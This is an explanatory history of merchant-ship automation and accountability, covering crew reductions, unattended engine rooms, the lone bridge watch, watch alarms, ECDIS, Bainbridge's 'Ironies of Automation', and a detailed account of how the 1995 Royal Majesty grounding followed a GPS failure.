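# Ship automation and human accountability from the 1960s to 2026

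## Who runs a ship, what was automated, and who answers for it

Ship automation is the use of machines to do work that a ship's crew once did, such as steering, tending the engine, working out the ship's position and watching for other vessels. The first of these machines reached merchant ships before the Second World War. Since the 1960s, owners have used them to sail with smaller crews, usually adding one device and cutting one post at a time.

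### The crew of a cargo ship around 1960

A cargo ship of that period needed people awake at all hours on the bridge, where the officers navigated, and in the engine room, deep in the hull. The master, commonly called the captain, commanded the ship and was legally responsible for its safe navigation. Below the master, officers known as mates ran the deck department, and a chief engineer ran the engine department.

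Both departments divided the day into watches, four-hour periods when assigned crew members ran the bridge or the engine room. Three teams took turns, four hours on and eight off, so whoever came on at midnight came on again at noon. The National Academies' *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*, a 1990 study of crewing on American ships, describes an ordinary watch on a steamship of the 1960s. On the bridge, a mate was officer of the watch, in charge of navigation. One seaman, the helmsman, steered, another kept lookout, and a third relieved them. In the engine room, a licensed engineer worked the same four hours with one crew member tending the boilers and another oiling the machinery. Including cooks, stewards, maintenance workers and a radio officer, such a ship carried about 45 people.

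The officer of the watch found the ship's position by taking bearings of landmarks or measuring the height of the sun and stars, then pencilled it on a paper chart. Between those fixes the officer used dead reckoning, an estimate from the last known position, course and speed that leaves out wind and current. To change speed, the officer rang an order down to the engine room and an engineer worked the controls. This was laborious, but the crew did much of their checking in the course of the work. An officer who had just worked out a position from three bearings knew how far to trust it, and an engineer walking round a hot engine heard when one of its bearings started to fail.

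### What the machines took over

The main devices arrived roughly in this order, though a new ship might have one decades before an old ship did.

| Technology | When merchant ships took it up | What it took over |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 1920s | Holds a set compass course, which a helmsman had done by hand. |
| Radar | 1940s | Finds ships and coastlines in fog and darkness, where a lookout sees little. |
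| Remote engine control | 1960s | Lets the bridge change engine speed directly, without an engineer at the controls. |
| Automatic radar plotting | 1970s | Calculates where other ships are heading and how close they will pass, which officers had worked out in pencil. |
| Satellite positioning | A few ships from the late 1960s; general use in the 1990s with GPS | Gives a continuous position in place of bearings and star sights. |
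| Integrated bridge system | 1980s and 1990s | Links position, radar, chart and autopilot so that the ship can steer a planned route, and spares the officer the work of carrying figures from one instrument to the next. |
| ECDIS (Electronic Chart Display and Information System) | 1990s; compulsory on most large ships during the 2010s | Shows the ship moving on an approved electronic chart, in place of plotting on paper. |
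| Watch alarm, or BNWAS (Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System) | 2000s; compulsory in stages from 2011 | Calls for help if the officer of the watch does not respond at set intervals, which a second person on the bridge would once have noticed. |

Unlike everything above it in the table, the watch alarm does none of the traditional work of navigation. It guards against the only officer on the bridge falling asleep, a danger that grew as bridge crews shrank.

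American engine rooms were automated in small steps, according to the National Academies study. Automatic boiler controls removed the boiler attendants from the watch in 1964. In the early 1970s centralised controls and a throttle on the bridge removed the oilers, leaving one engineer on each watch. Diesel engines then made the unattended machinery space possible. This is an engine room certified to run for set periods with nobody in it, with alarms that call a duty engineer. Engineers stopped standing watches and spent the day on maintenance. By the late 1980s the German "Ship of the Future" had its propulsion, navigation and communication controls on the bridge, where a computer combined satellite and other data to show the ship's position on an electronic chart. The motive was mostly financial. European owners cut crews in the 1960s because they could not find enough sailors, and again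 in the 1980s because freight markets had collapsed.

### Who writes the rules and who judges afterwards

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, writes the international safety rules for ships but has no inspectors to enforce them on board. Enforcement is the duty of the flag state, the country where the owner has registered the ship. Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, quoted in IMO's *Surveys, Verifications and Certification*, requires a flag state to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over its ships. The flag state certifies their equipment and sets their minimum crew. Countries whose ports a ship visits may also inspect it.

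Three IMO conventions come up repeatedly. The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* covers equipment, and succeeded a treaty first agreed in 1914 after the loss of the *Titanic*. It also requires governments to ensure that ships carry enough competent crew, and requires the company that runs a ship to keep a safety management system. The *International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW)* covers training and watchkeeping. Before governments adopted it in 1978, each country set its own standards, which varied widely. The 2010 revision added training in ECDIS. *COLREG* is the 1972 set of rules for avoiding collisions. Its Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means, and Rule 7 warns against assumptions from "scanty radar information". The collision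 rules have thus treated instruments as an addition to the human lookout for half a century.

Flag states leave much of the technical checking to classification societies, private bodies that publish standards for hulls and machinery and survey ships against them. IACS (2022), the societies' international association, estimates that its members class over 90 per cent of the tonnage in international trade. It also notes that a society has no control over how a ship is crewed, operated or maintained between surveys. A class certificate is therefore evidence about equipment such as radar or steering gear, but very weak evidence about the people using it. Insurers, lenders and charterers still rely on the certificates, according to IACS's *Class societies in a nutshell* (2022). One group of insurers pays for damage to the ship itself, and mutual clubs of shipowners cover the owner's liabilities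 to others.

In shipping, a casualty is an accident to a ship or to anyone on it, whether or not anybody is hurt. SOLAS requires the flag state to investigate the most serious casualties. *Casualty Investigations* (2026), from the International Union of Marine Insurance, gives the threshold as the total loss of the ship, a death, or severe damage to the environment. No rule sets a deadline for the investigation.

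Casualty investigators and courts do different jobs. Under the policy in IMO's *Casualty*, a safety investigation does not apportion blame or determine liability; its sole purpose is to find out what contributed to the accident so that it does not happen again. Courts decide whether a master committed a crime, whether an owner must pay for lost cargo, or whether an insurer may refuse a claim. The two jobs are less separate than the policy suggests, because readers generally infer fault from an investigator's account of the causes. Under an earlier IMO text, the *Code for the Investigation of Marine Casualties and Incidents*, investigators were to report causes in full even if readers might do so.

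### Doing the work, controlling the outcome, answering for it

Automation can separate three things that went together on the old bridge: doing a task, controlling its outcome, and being accountable for it. Control here means the practical ability to notice a problem and change the outcome in time. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome to an inquiry, a court, an employer or an insurer.

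The grounding of the *Sage Catherine Lane* shows the difference between steering a ship, controlling it and being accountable for it. The captain engaged the autopilot and left the wheelhouse while the vessel was passing through St. Marys Entrance, a narrow channel between two jetties on the American Atlantic coast. The autopilot failed, the rudder went to port, and the vessel ran aground. The autopilot had been steering, but nobody had control because nobody was in a position to see the swing and correct it. The captain was accountable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was his decision to leave the wheelhouse, and wrote that using an autopilot does not relieve an operator of the duty to keep a proper watch.

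On a ship's bridge, one person hands accountability to another explicitly. The STCW text that Australia's maritime regulator, AMSA, reprinted in *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) makes the officer of the watch the master's representative. If the master comes on to the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master specifically takes over and both understand this. When an autopilot takes over a task, accountability stays with the person who already held it. Below deck, the definitions in the *Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* likewise give the duty engineer for an unattended machinery space the same level of responsibility as an engineer in charge of a watch, though the duty engineer may be asleep in a cabin when the alarm rings.

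It is harder to say who has control, because nobody formally hands it over. The person nominally in charge loses some control when they know less about what is happening or have less practice in dealing with it.

### Bainbridge's argument

The standard account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about factories and power stations by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and wants to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The designer automates the tasks that are easy to specify and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including the hardest cases. The operator must now watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

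Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshot and oscillated around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the process works, which people build by acting and seeing the result, and their sense of its current state. In the plants she described, manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time for that. Because something is already wrong by then, the operator needs more than ordinary skill but has less. Bainbridge suspected that the first generation of automated plants was relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never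 acquire.

Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. A ship's watch lasts four hours. The comparison is inexact, because an officer on a bridge also walks about, looks out of the window and talks to the lookout. It fits best when the officer is monitoring an instrument that has never yet been wrong. Alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a log helps less than managers hope, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An officer who copies a position from a receiver onto a chart every hour is doing much the same kind of work.

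In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where manual control is impossible. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least experience of dealing with trouble.

Bainbridge did not argue for removing automation, and some of the experiments she cited supported its use. In one, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. She also allowed that a person can take over safely if the process can be left for a few minutes while they work out what is wrong. On a ship, there is usually time for that in mid-ocean but not between two jetties. Her paper offers no evidence from ships, so judging how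 far her argument holds at sea requires maritime evidence.

The 2006 accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* fits this pattern closely. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, a 2017 tribute by the retired NTSB investigator Barry Strauch, retells it. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's integrated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on its steering to silence the alarms, then handed the watch to the second mate and left. The second mate did not know about the settings. He switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, but overcorrected as a beginner would. The swings grew until the ship, which carried more than 4,000 people, leaned 24 degrees and 298 people were hurt. Strauch chose the case because it fits, so it cannot show how often a mate in the same position steadies the ship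 and nobody writes a report.

Investigators use the term over-reliance for trusting an automated system without the independent checks that would reveal its failure. The NTSB's 1997 *Safety Recommendation* on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995, listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of their integrated bridge system first in its probable cause. The NTSB used the word again for the *Radiance of the Seas*, which struck a pier in Alaska while its bridge team was docking using an electronic chart that showed the pier inaccurately.

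Mode confusion means acting on a wrong belief about which state an automated system is in. For example, a satellite receiver that loses its signal may keep displaying a position calculated by dead reckoning, and an officer who does not know it has switched will mistake the estimate for a measurement. The Alaska case was different because the chart data were wrong regardless of the equipment's state. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, traced mode-related surprises to machines that act without a new command, users' incomplete understanding of how the machine works, and weak feedback about what it is doing. The term "over-reliance" describes a failure by the crew, while "mode confusion" leaves room to ask why the display let them believe what they did.

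Each kind of evidence on how these changes affected ships has a weakness. Rules and crew lists record what was required on paper, and practice could differ a great deal. The National Academies study found that before the late 1960s American ships typically carried up to twice their legal minimum crew because unions had bargained for it. Casualty investigations give the richest detail, but they cover only ships that had accidents, and investigators know the outcome. Lützhöft and Dekker argued that data that hindsight shows to have been available may not have been observable at the time. Accident statistics cover far more ships, but it is hard to separate causes in them. Collisions in the Strait of Dover fell from 60 in the years 1956 to 1960 to 16 two decades later. IMO credits the drop to traffic lanes, but owners were automating their fleets in the same years. Simulator experiments can isolate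 a cause, but the crews know they are being tested, and the experiments can include only faults that someone has thought of. Researchers who interview and observe seafarers on board see real work, but only on the few ships whose owners let them in. Court judgments are the best evidence of who finally answered for an accident, but they cover only disputes that the parties failed to settle. A judge also decides the legal question in front of the court, such as whether the owner had made the ship fit for its voyage, which may be quite different from the question of how the machines had changed the crew's work.

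## What rules and crew lists show about shrinking watches

Each cut in a ship's crew needed approval, so the cuts were recorded. In the United States, a Coast Guard inspection officer set the number of watchkeepers for each ship based on its equipment, route and trade. The ship's certificate then listed the minimum deck, engine and radio crew. The National Academies found that from the late 1960s, union contracts that had required far larger crews began to adopt the certificate's minimum. Once contracts no longer required extra crew, the Coast Guard's minimum largely determined how many people were awake on an American ship at night.

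### The engine room loses its watch

The Great Lakes vessel *William G. Mather* was the first American steamship to sail with a smaller crew because of automation. In *Machinery Space Automation and the History of Coast Guard Testing Requirements*, Guild and Peter (2020) date the change to 1964, when the Bailey Meter Company automated the ship's boiler and the Coast Guard agreed to a reduced watch. In July of that year, the cargo ship *Mormacargo* put to sea with an engine that one person on the bridge could control directly.

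A 1967 article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares the *Mormacargo*'s crew of 35 with the 49 on a conventional ship, the *American Challenger*. Monthly wages were $37,304 on the *Mormacargo* and $48,964 on the *American Challenger*, a difference of almost $3.5 million over a working life of 25 years, or about a third of the price of the ship. Engine automation was only one reason for the smaller crew. The new ships also had protective coatings that needed little repainting, hydraulic hatch covers and a galley next to the mess rooms, which saved work for sailors and cooks.

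The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1969), usually known by its number, NVIC 1-69, starts from the ordinary steamship engine-room watch of a licensed engineer, a fireman at the boiler and an oiler. Besides their set duties, all three detected fires, floods and failing machinery by "sight, sound, smell and engineering judgement or intuition". A device could regulate a boiler, but people who might notice any kind of trouble were harder to replace, because a designer had to decide beforehand which kinds the equipment would detect.

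The circular tied each reduction in the watch to equipment.

| Who remained on each watch | What the owner had to install |
|---|---|
| A licensed engineer and one other qualified person | An automatic boiler, or a self-regulating one with other labour-saving devices |
| A licensed engineer alone | An automatic boiler, engine control from the bridge, and all instruments and controls at one station in the engine room |
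| Nobody | All of this, plus extensive alarms, fire and flood detection, and duplicates of vital machinery that start by themselves |

A diesel ship has no main boiler to tend, so its owner could start with a single engineer on watch. Some European owners had already gone further. According to the Naval Institute article, the Danish diesel tanker *Selma Dan* had run without an engine-room watch since April 1964, with engine controls on the bridge and an alarm to summon engineers. American owners, who mostly ran steamships, did not adopt large slow-speed diesels until the 1970s.

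Before accepting an unattended engine room, the U.S. Coast Guard reviewed the plans, waited for a period of proven operation, put its own observers on board and approved the maintenance programme. If equipment proved inadequate, the owner had to replace it or put people back. Owners could cut one or more junior engineers and end the round-the-clock watch, but they had to keep enough qualified engineers to run the plant by hand after a control failure, make emergency repairs and carry out inspections. Converting existing ships caused enough trouble that the Coast Guard's *Main Propulsion Boiler Automation* (1973) warned owners about the problems.

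### A night with nobody below

The international rules grew partly out of this American work. In 1970 the United States submitted NVIC 1-69 to IMCO, as IMO was called until 1982. The following year IMCO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971), adopted as resolution A.211(VII), defined a machinery space as unattended if alarms and instruments compensate for moving the watchkeeper to a place where they cannot directly see, smell, touch or hear the start of a danger. An engineer in a control room next to the engine may therefore count as absent, unless the room has an effective view of the machinery and somebody also physically inspects the machinery at reasonable intervals.

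Governments made the requirements binding through amendments to Chapter II-1 of SOLAS, which took effect on 1 September 1984. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery; Supplemental Guidance* (1984) reprints them. IMCO had wanted safety maintained "so far as is reasonable and practicable". SOLAS was stricter, requiring a ship with an unattended engine room to be as safe as one with a staffed engine room in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring.

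Together, the American guidance and the international rules produce roughly this routine. Before leaving for the night, an engineer walks round the plant and checks that nothing loose can shift, that the standby machinery is ready to start, that there is no obvious fire or flooding hazard, and that everything is running properly. A checklist guards against ordinary omissions, such as forgetting to clean a strainer or fill a fuel tank. The engineer then hands control of the engine to the bridge. This transfer can be made only from the engine room or its control room, and an indicator at each position shows which one has control. A selector switch connects the alarms to the engineers' cabins, and SOLAS requires that at least one cabin always stay connected.

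Suppose the lubricating oil pressure drops at three in the morning. A second pump starts by itself. If a generator fails instead, a standby takes over, within 30 seconds under the American guidance. An alarm sounds at the control station and in the duty engineer's cabin, and also on the bridge if the officer of the watch needs to know or act. The engineer goes below and accepts the alarm, and the bridge can see that someone has done so. The warning light stays on until the fault is gone, and accepting one alarm does not block the next. If nobody responds at the control station within a limited time, the system calls the other engineers.

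When a malfunction creates an immediate danger, the affected part of the plant shuts itself down without waiting for an engineer. SOLAS limits the automatic stopping of the main engine to cases that could lead to serious damage, complete breakdown or explosion, and IMCO's resolution called for an override on the bridge for emergencies. Stopping the engine close to rocks may be worse than letting it run until it is ruined. If the remote control system fails, the engine should normally keep its preset speed and direction until an engineer takes over at the engine.

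These arrangements let the officer of the watch set the engine's speed directly, stop it in an emergency, and override an automatic shutdown, powers that a bridge officer in 1960 did not have. But the officer still lacked an engineer's understanding of a fault. The engineer was some minutes away and possibly asleep, while the chief engineer and the master remained responsible for the plant and the ship respectively.

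Designers tried to turn some of the engineer's judgement into rules, but nothing replaced the judgement that nobody thought to write into a rule. The 1969 circular required an alarm if the pumps that clear water from the bottom of the engine room ran too often, because frequent pumping may be the first sign of a serious leak. An engineer on watch might have heard the pumps running too often.

### What the regulators expected to go wrong

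In 1988 the Coast Guard replaced its circulars with binding regulations. Its reasons for the final rule, *Vital System Automation* (Federal Register, 1988), included at least 78 casualties involving automation on American ships in 1985 and 1986. The Coast Guard assumed that any automated equipment can fail catastrophically, however well designed, and thought that regulations written to prevent every failure might even make ships less safe. It concentrated instead on making sure that equipment fails into a safe state, that a crew member promptly finds out, and that the crew has another way to run the ship and knows how to use it. Designers had to plan for one failure at a time, with its consequences, because there were too many possible combinations of failures to consider.

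Bainbridge's strongest doubt was whether a crew could really take over. One commenter on the draft proposed that an inspector pick a crew member at random to carry out the tests, to see how well the crew knew the vessel. The Coast Guard refused, saying the tests were meant to evaluate the equipment, not the crew's abilities. Licences did little to show whether a crew knew its vessel. *Legal and Regulatory Issues*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1990 study, points out that an American licence then covered nearly any type of vessel and came up for renewal every five years. Airline pilots, by contrast, had to qualify on the particular aircraft they flew.

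The 1988 rule also moved some responsibility from the regulator to the owner. In 1969 the Coast Guard had called maintenance the key to successful automation and insisted on approving each ship's maintenance programme in advance. Under the new rule, it left the content of the programme to the operator and judged the results during a trial period and at later inspections. By then a large ship might have 1,000 to 2,000 monitoring points to maintain. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that in January 2026 the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology was asking IMO to write performance standards specifically for engine-room alarm systems.

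### One ship design, two crews

The National Academies compared the crews of four generations of ship and gave two figures for the German "Ship of the Future". The table below follows that comparison but includes officers and specialists, such as the boatswain and electrician, only in the total.

| Ship | Total crew | Deck hands | Engine hands | Hands for both | Catering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
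| American steamship, 1960s | 45 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| American ship with a maintenance department, late 1980s | 21 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| German "Ship of the Future", early 1980s, German flag | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The same German design, American flag | 21 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Japanese "Pioneer" ship, late 1980s | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The two German rows are the most useful because they show the same ship under different flags. Technology made a crew of 14 possible, but law and labour contracts kept it at 21.

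The main law, from 1915, required an American merchant ship to divide its sailors, firemen and oilers into at least three watches at sea, so the owner needed three people to fill each post on a watch. The law was hard to apply to engineers who now worked by day and slept at night. It also barred a seaman from working alternately on deck and in the engine room. On the German-flag ship, four crew members did both.

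The Coast Guard got around this rule by allowing maintenance departments, usually of five people, who stood no watches and could work anywhere on the ship. Two court cases supported the arrangement, but the National Academies thought its legal basis was tenuous. If a master used one of the five to strengthen a watch in bad weather, the old rule applied to that person again. The law explained only part of the gap. The study estimated that a typical American ship could legally have sailed with about 17 people, but most carried a little over 20. American President Lines had bought container ships designed for 11 and was sailing them with 21.

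International law did not set a crew size either. SOLAS gave no figure, and a 1981 IMO resolution urged governments to give each ship a document stating its minimum safe crew but recommended no numbers outside the bridge watch. The Coast Guard accepted the documents of other flag states, so foreign ships could enter American ports with crews too small to be legal on an American ship of the same design. A safe crewing document therefore shows what one government was willing to approve, but it is only weak evidence of how many people the ship needed.

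### Trials in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands

Japan cut its crews most deliberately. After the first experiments in 1979, companies tested each new pattern on working ships before the government wrote it into the crewing laws.

| Crew | Trials at sea from | What changed | Position by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1981 | Hands worked in both departments; officers qualified in both filled the junior posts | Law in 1983; 145 ships by April 1985 |
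| 16 | 1982 | Officers qualified in both also took the second officer's and second engineer's posts; specially trained hands kept bridge watches | Law in 1986; 98 ships |
| 14 | 1986 | The bridge took over all deck, engine and radio watch functions | Trial |
| 11 | April 1987 | More controls moved to the wing of the bridge, and the galley needed less labour | Trial on seven ships |

Japan waited for trial results before changing the law, but it began the trial with 16 people before the crew of 18 became law. The National Academies reported that the trials were successful without explaining how success was measured. This matters because a ship can run for several years on an exhausted crew without a serious accident. Still, the trials tested a way of organising people as well as a set of machines.

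Germany did the same on a smaller scale. The shipping company Hapag-Lloyd ran four ships for 18 months with crews of 18, each including seven general-purpose hands. In 1984 the government changed its rules to allow a crew of 19 on even the largest ships if the owner organised the work this way. From 1987 the industry stopped training separate deck and engine hands. It had also begun to retrain officers, so that someone with a senior licence in one department could earn a middle-ranking one in the other.

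The Dutch had started earliest, around 1970, and their crew lists are the clearest example of how such lists could mislead. From the late 1970s Dutch ships carried highly trained mechanics qualified for both deck and engine work, but by most reports they kept doing either traditional deck or engine jobs. Modern automated ships did not have enough highly skilled work for them. Later some became supervisors on ships crewed largely by untrained seafarers from poorer countries.

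American regulators had also insisted on trials, but only of a particular ship's equipment. The National Academies described the American method as simply replacing people with technology, with little change in how the remaining crew divided the work. When a post disappeared, its odd jobs probably fell to whoever was left. The law protected those people poorly, because its limit of eight hours a day did not apply to voluntary overtime, and courts counted overtime under a union contract as voluntary. Crews commonly worked 10 to 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Crew lists do not record these extra duties and hours, and they cannot show whether ships with smaller crews had more accidents.

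Companies also differed in where they moved the responsibilities of the posts that had been cut. Under what the study calls the airline model, management and maintenance moved ashore and the crew mainly took the ship from port to port. Other companies instead gave the master and heads of department their own budgets and maintenance plans. In either case, IMO guidelines of 1989 gave the master overriding responsibility on board for safety, and urged companies to correct the defects that masters reported. Under the airline model, a master could therefore be answerable for a ship whose upkeep was mostly managed by an office on land.

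### The bridge, from four people to one

The bridge watch shrank more slowly than the engine-room watch. The first post to go was the seaman who relieved the helmsman and the lookout, a job that had little to do with navigation. Many American ships had dropped it by the early 1970s. Owners had put a toilet and drinking water on the same deck as the wheelhouse, and a call system woke the next watch, so nobody had to leave the bridge.

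The deck officers' union, the Masters, Mates and Pilots, expected further cuts and opposed them. In the 1967 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, its spokesman argued that the basic nature of a deck officer's craft had changed little in two centuries, and that putting radar or engine controls on the bridge was not in itself automation. When an autopilot was steering on the open sea, the main reason for having a second person on the bridge was to keep a lookout.

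Rule 5 of COLREG requires a proper lookout at all times but doesn't specify how many people are needed. *Lookouts*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, describes lookout as "a function to be performed by a member of a navigational watch". The STCW rules determine whether that member must be someone other than the officer. They require the lookout to give the task full attention and take on no duty that could interfere with it. A helmsman who is steering does not count as the lookout, except on a small ship with a clear view all round.

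There is an exception for daylight, which was already in Hong Kong's *Merchant Shipping (Certification and Watchkeeping) Regulations* (1984) and which the National Maritime Center, the Coast Guard's licensing office, later reproduced from the STCW Code. The officer of the watch may be the only lookout by day on three conditions, which apply afresh on each occasion:

- Someone has assessed the situation carefully and established "without doubt" that it is safe.
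- The assessment takes full account of all relevant factors, including the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers.
- Help is immediately available if the situation changes.

On paper, the last condition preserves control because a second person can be on the bridge at short notice. But the officer has to call that person, so must first notice that something has changed. An officer who has dozed off or is absorbed in a screen may never call. The second seaman on the old bridge could see for himself that the officer was in trouble. The officer's accountability did not change. The STCW wording in South Africa's *Principles to be observed in keeping a navigational watch* makes the officer "primarily responsible at all times" for the safe navigation of the ship.

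### The night trials

Shipowners had an interest in extending the exception to night sailing. A compulsory night lookout keeps at least two or three seamen on the crew list, because the dark hours span several watches. In the 1990s some governments let ships try sailing at night with one officer alone on the bridge.

According to MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, the trials stopped one year under pressure from several member states, and the next year an IMO meeting revived them until the end of 1997. Governments were then to review the results and reconsider whether to amend the STCW convention. They left the rule unchanged, and the STCW Code still allows a lone lookout only in daylight. MarineLink's account shows that governments disagreed, but it does not give the trials' results, so it cannot settle whether the lone officers did worse. The refusal to amend the rule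 shows that enough governments were unwilling to accept the risk, but not how large the risk was.

Using the officer of the watch as the only lookout in darkness remained a concern. After a container ship was lost in British waters, causing oil pollution, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) strongly advised ships against it.

### Watch alarms and electronic charts become compulsory

In June 2009, IMO amended SOLAS to require both the watch alarm and ECDIS, and phased in the requirements by type and size of ship. Existing ships had until their first survey after the date shown. Sizes are in gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

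| From 1 July | Watch alarm | ECDIS |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | New passenger ships, and new cargo ships of 150 or more | |
| 2012 | Existing passenger ships, and existing cargo ships of 3,000 or more | New passenger ships of 500 or more, new tankers of 3,000 or more |
| 2013 | Existing cargo ships of 500 to 3,000 | New dry cargo ships of 10,000 or more |
| 2014 | Existing cargo ships of 150 to 500 | New dry cargo ships of 3,000 to 10,000, existing passenger ships of 500 or more |
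| 2015 | | Existing tankers of 3,000 or more |
| 2016 | | Existing dry cargo ships of 50,000 or more |
| 2017 | | Existing dry cargo ships of 20,000 to 50,000 |
| 2018 | | Existing dry cargo ships of 10,000 to 20,000 |

The watch alarm counts down 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does not reset it, a light flashes on the bridge, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds there. After another 15 seconds it sounds where the master or a backup officer can hear it, and after another 90 seconds it can call other members of the crew. In 1969, NVIC 1-69 had already required what it called a dead man alarm for any engineer alone on watch, and that alarm also had to sound on the bridge unless the engineer kept acknowledging it. No equivalent international rule covered the officer on the bridge until 2011, more than 25 years after regulations had allowed that officer to stand a daytime watch alone.

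A watch alarm restores only a small part of what a second person on watch provided, because an officer who is awake but mistaken about the ship's position will still reset it.

ECDIS left the same officer in charge of the watch. Dry cargo ships under 10,000 gross tonnage that were already in service did not have to fit ECDIS, so for years officers could move between ships with quite different equipment.

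### Logbooks and real watches

These documents all describe the watch that crews were supposed to keep. *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, compares that with what inspectors found on board. It counts 81 collisions, groundings and contacts that the agency had investigated since June 2009. In 20 of them, the officer had been alone on the bridge in darkness or poor visibility, someone had switched off the watch alarm, or both. The figure covers only ships that had accidents, and it does not separate the missing lookouts from the disabled alarms.

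Crews regarded the watch alarm as a nuisance. On some older ships it was a separate box that the officer had to reset by hand, although newer systems could reset themselves when they sensed movement or the use of other equipment. The key or code was often on the bridge, within reach of the officer the alarm was meant to check. The ship's voyage data recorder did not store whether the alarm was on, so an inspector or auditor could not find out afterwards.

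Some crews had also falsified deck logs, watch schedules and records of rest to avoid penalties from their own company or from port inspectors. A log showing an officer and a lookout on the bridge at two in the morning is therefore only moderate evidence that both were there. The MAIB traced part of the problem to crews at or near the legal minimum, which were too small to cover all the work on board. The seaman listed as the night lookout also chipped rust and painted by day, and the maintenance took priority. Such a ship could hold a valid crewing certificate from its flag state and still not have enough rested people to keep the lookout that the same state's rules required.

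## The Royal Majesty grounding of 1995 and two readings of it

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a sandbank about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane to Boston. Nobody was hurt. Five tugs pulled the ship off the next day, and repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

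The fullest account is the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The weather was clear, the sea was calm, the officers held valid certificates, and the investigators ruled out fatigue, so the case gives an unusually clear view of the equipment and how people used it. But the ship grounded in international waters, so the NTSB had no jurisdiction of its own and took part in a Coast Guard inquiry without power to call witnesses or demand records. Much of what is known about the watches also comes from the testimony of officers who had reason to defend their conduct.

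### A loose cable

The ship left port at noon on 9 June. The navigator had tested the equipment and found it "perfect". Half an hour after departure, he compared the GPS position with the one from Loran-C, a system that calculates position from radio signals sent by stations on land. The two were within about a mile of each other, a normal difference so far from the American coast.

At 12:52, 52 minutes after departure, the connection between the GPS antenna and its cable began to separate. The signal returned briefly at 13:09 and was lost for good by 13:12. The cable lay unsecured across the roof of the bridge, where anyone could trip over it, and crew members had painted over it at least twice. The NTSB could not determine why it came loose.

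The American company Raytheon had designed the GPS receiver in the 1980s, before the satellite system was complete. When the receiver lost its satellites, it switched to dead reckoning, using the ship's compass and speed log. It signalled the change in four ways, and none of them alerted the crew:

- It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch.
- It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer of the watch usually sat.
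- It closed a switch meant for a louder external alarm, which the installer had not connected.
- It marked the positions it was sending to the autopilot as invalid.

The German company STN Atlas made the autopilot and had not programmed it to read that mark. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or a frozen position, not moving estimates labeled as GPS. The industry's data standard had no code for a receiver working by dead reckoning, so each company had handled this in its own way. While the ship was being built, STN Atlas learned that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but nobody mentioned dead reckoning.

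The one remaining safeguard was a loud alarm that sounded if the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed however far the ship strayed. The autopilot kept steering the programmed route without correcting for wind or current.

### Half a mile an hour

The wind blew from the east-northeast at an average of about 16 knots (nautical miles per hour) and pushed the ship towards the west-southwest. The ship grounded at 22:25 the next evening, about 33 and a half hours after the first failure. It had drifted 17 nautical miles in that time, an average of roughly half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for almost 11 of the 17 miles. Wind pressing on the ship's tall sides probably accounts for much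 of the rest.

Half a mile sideways for every 14 miles forward is an error of about two degrees, and according to the bridge log, the ship's heading varied by one to three degrees anyway. The officers would have had trouble noticing the drift from one hour to the next even with true positions, which none of them was using. Every hour they copied the latitude and longitude from the GPS receiver onto the paper chart, so the marks followed the planned route exactly, as they would have at any rate of drift.

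The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had been relying on dead reckoning for 33 hours as they approached Nantucket, but they thought they had a satellite position accurate to 100 metres. A navigator in 1960 who knew he had relied on dead reckoning for that long would have been looking for an error in the ship's position.

### The missed cues

The letters stayed on the receiver all the way from Bermuda. They were between the two rows of figures that an officer had to read for each hourly fix, so the officers must have looked almost straight at them about 30 times. The officers knew what the letters meant, but they had often seen them during short losses of signal, which they called "chopping", and the NTSB thought they might have learned to pay them little attention.

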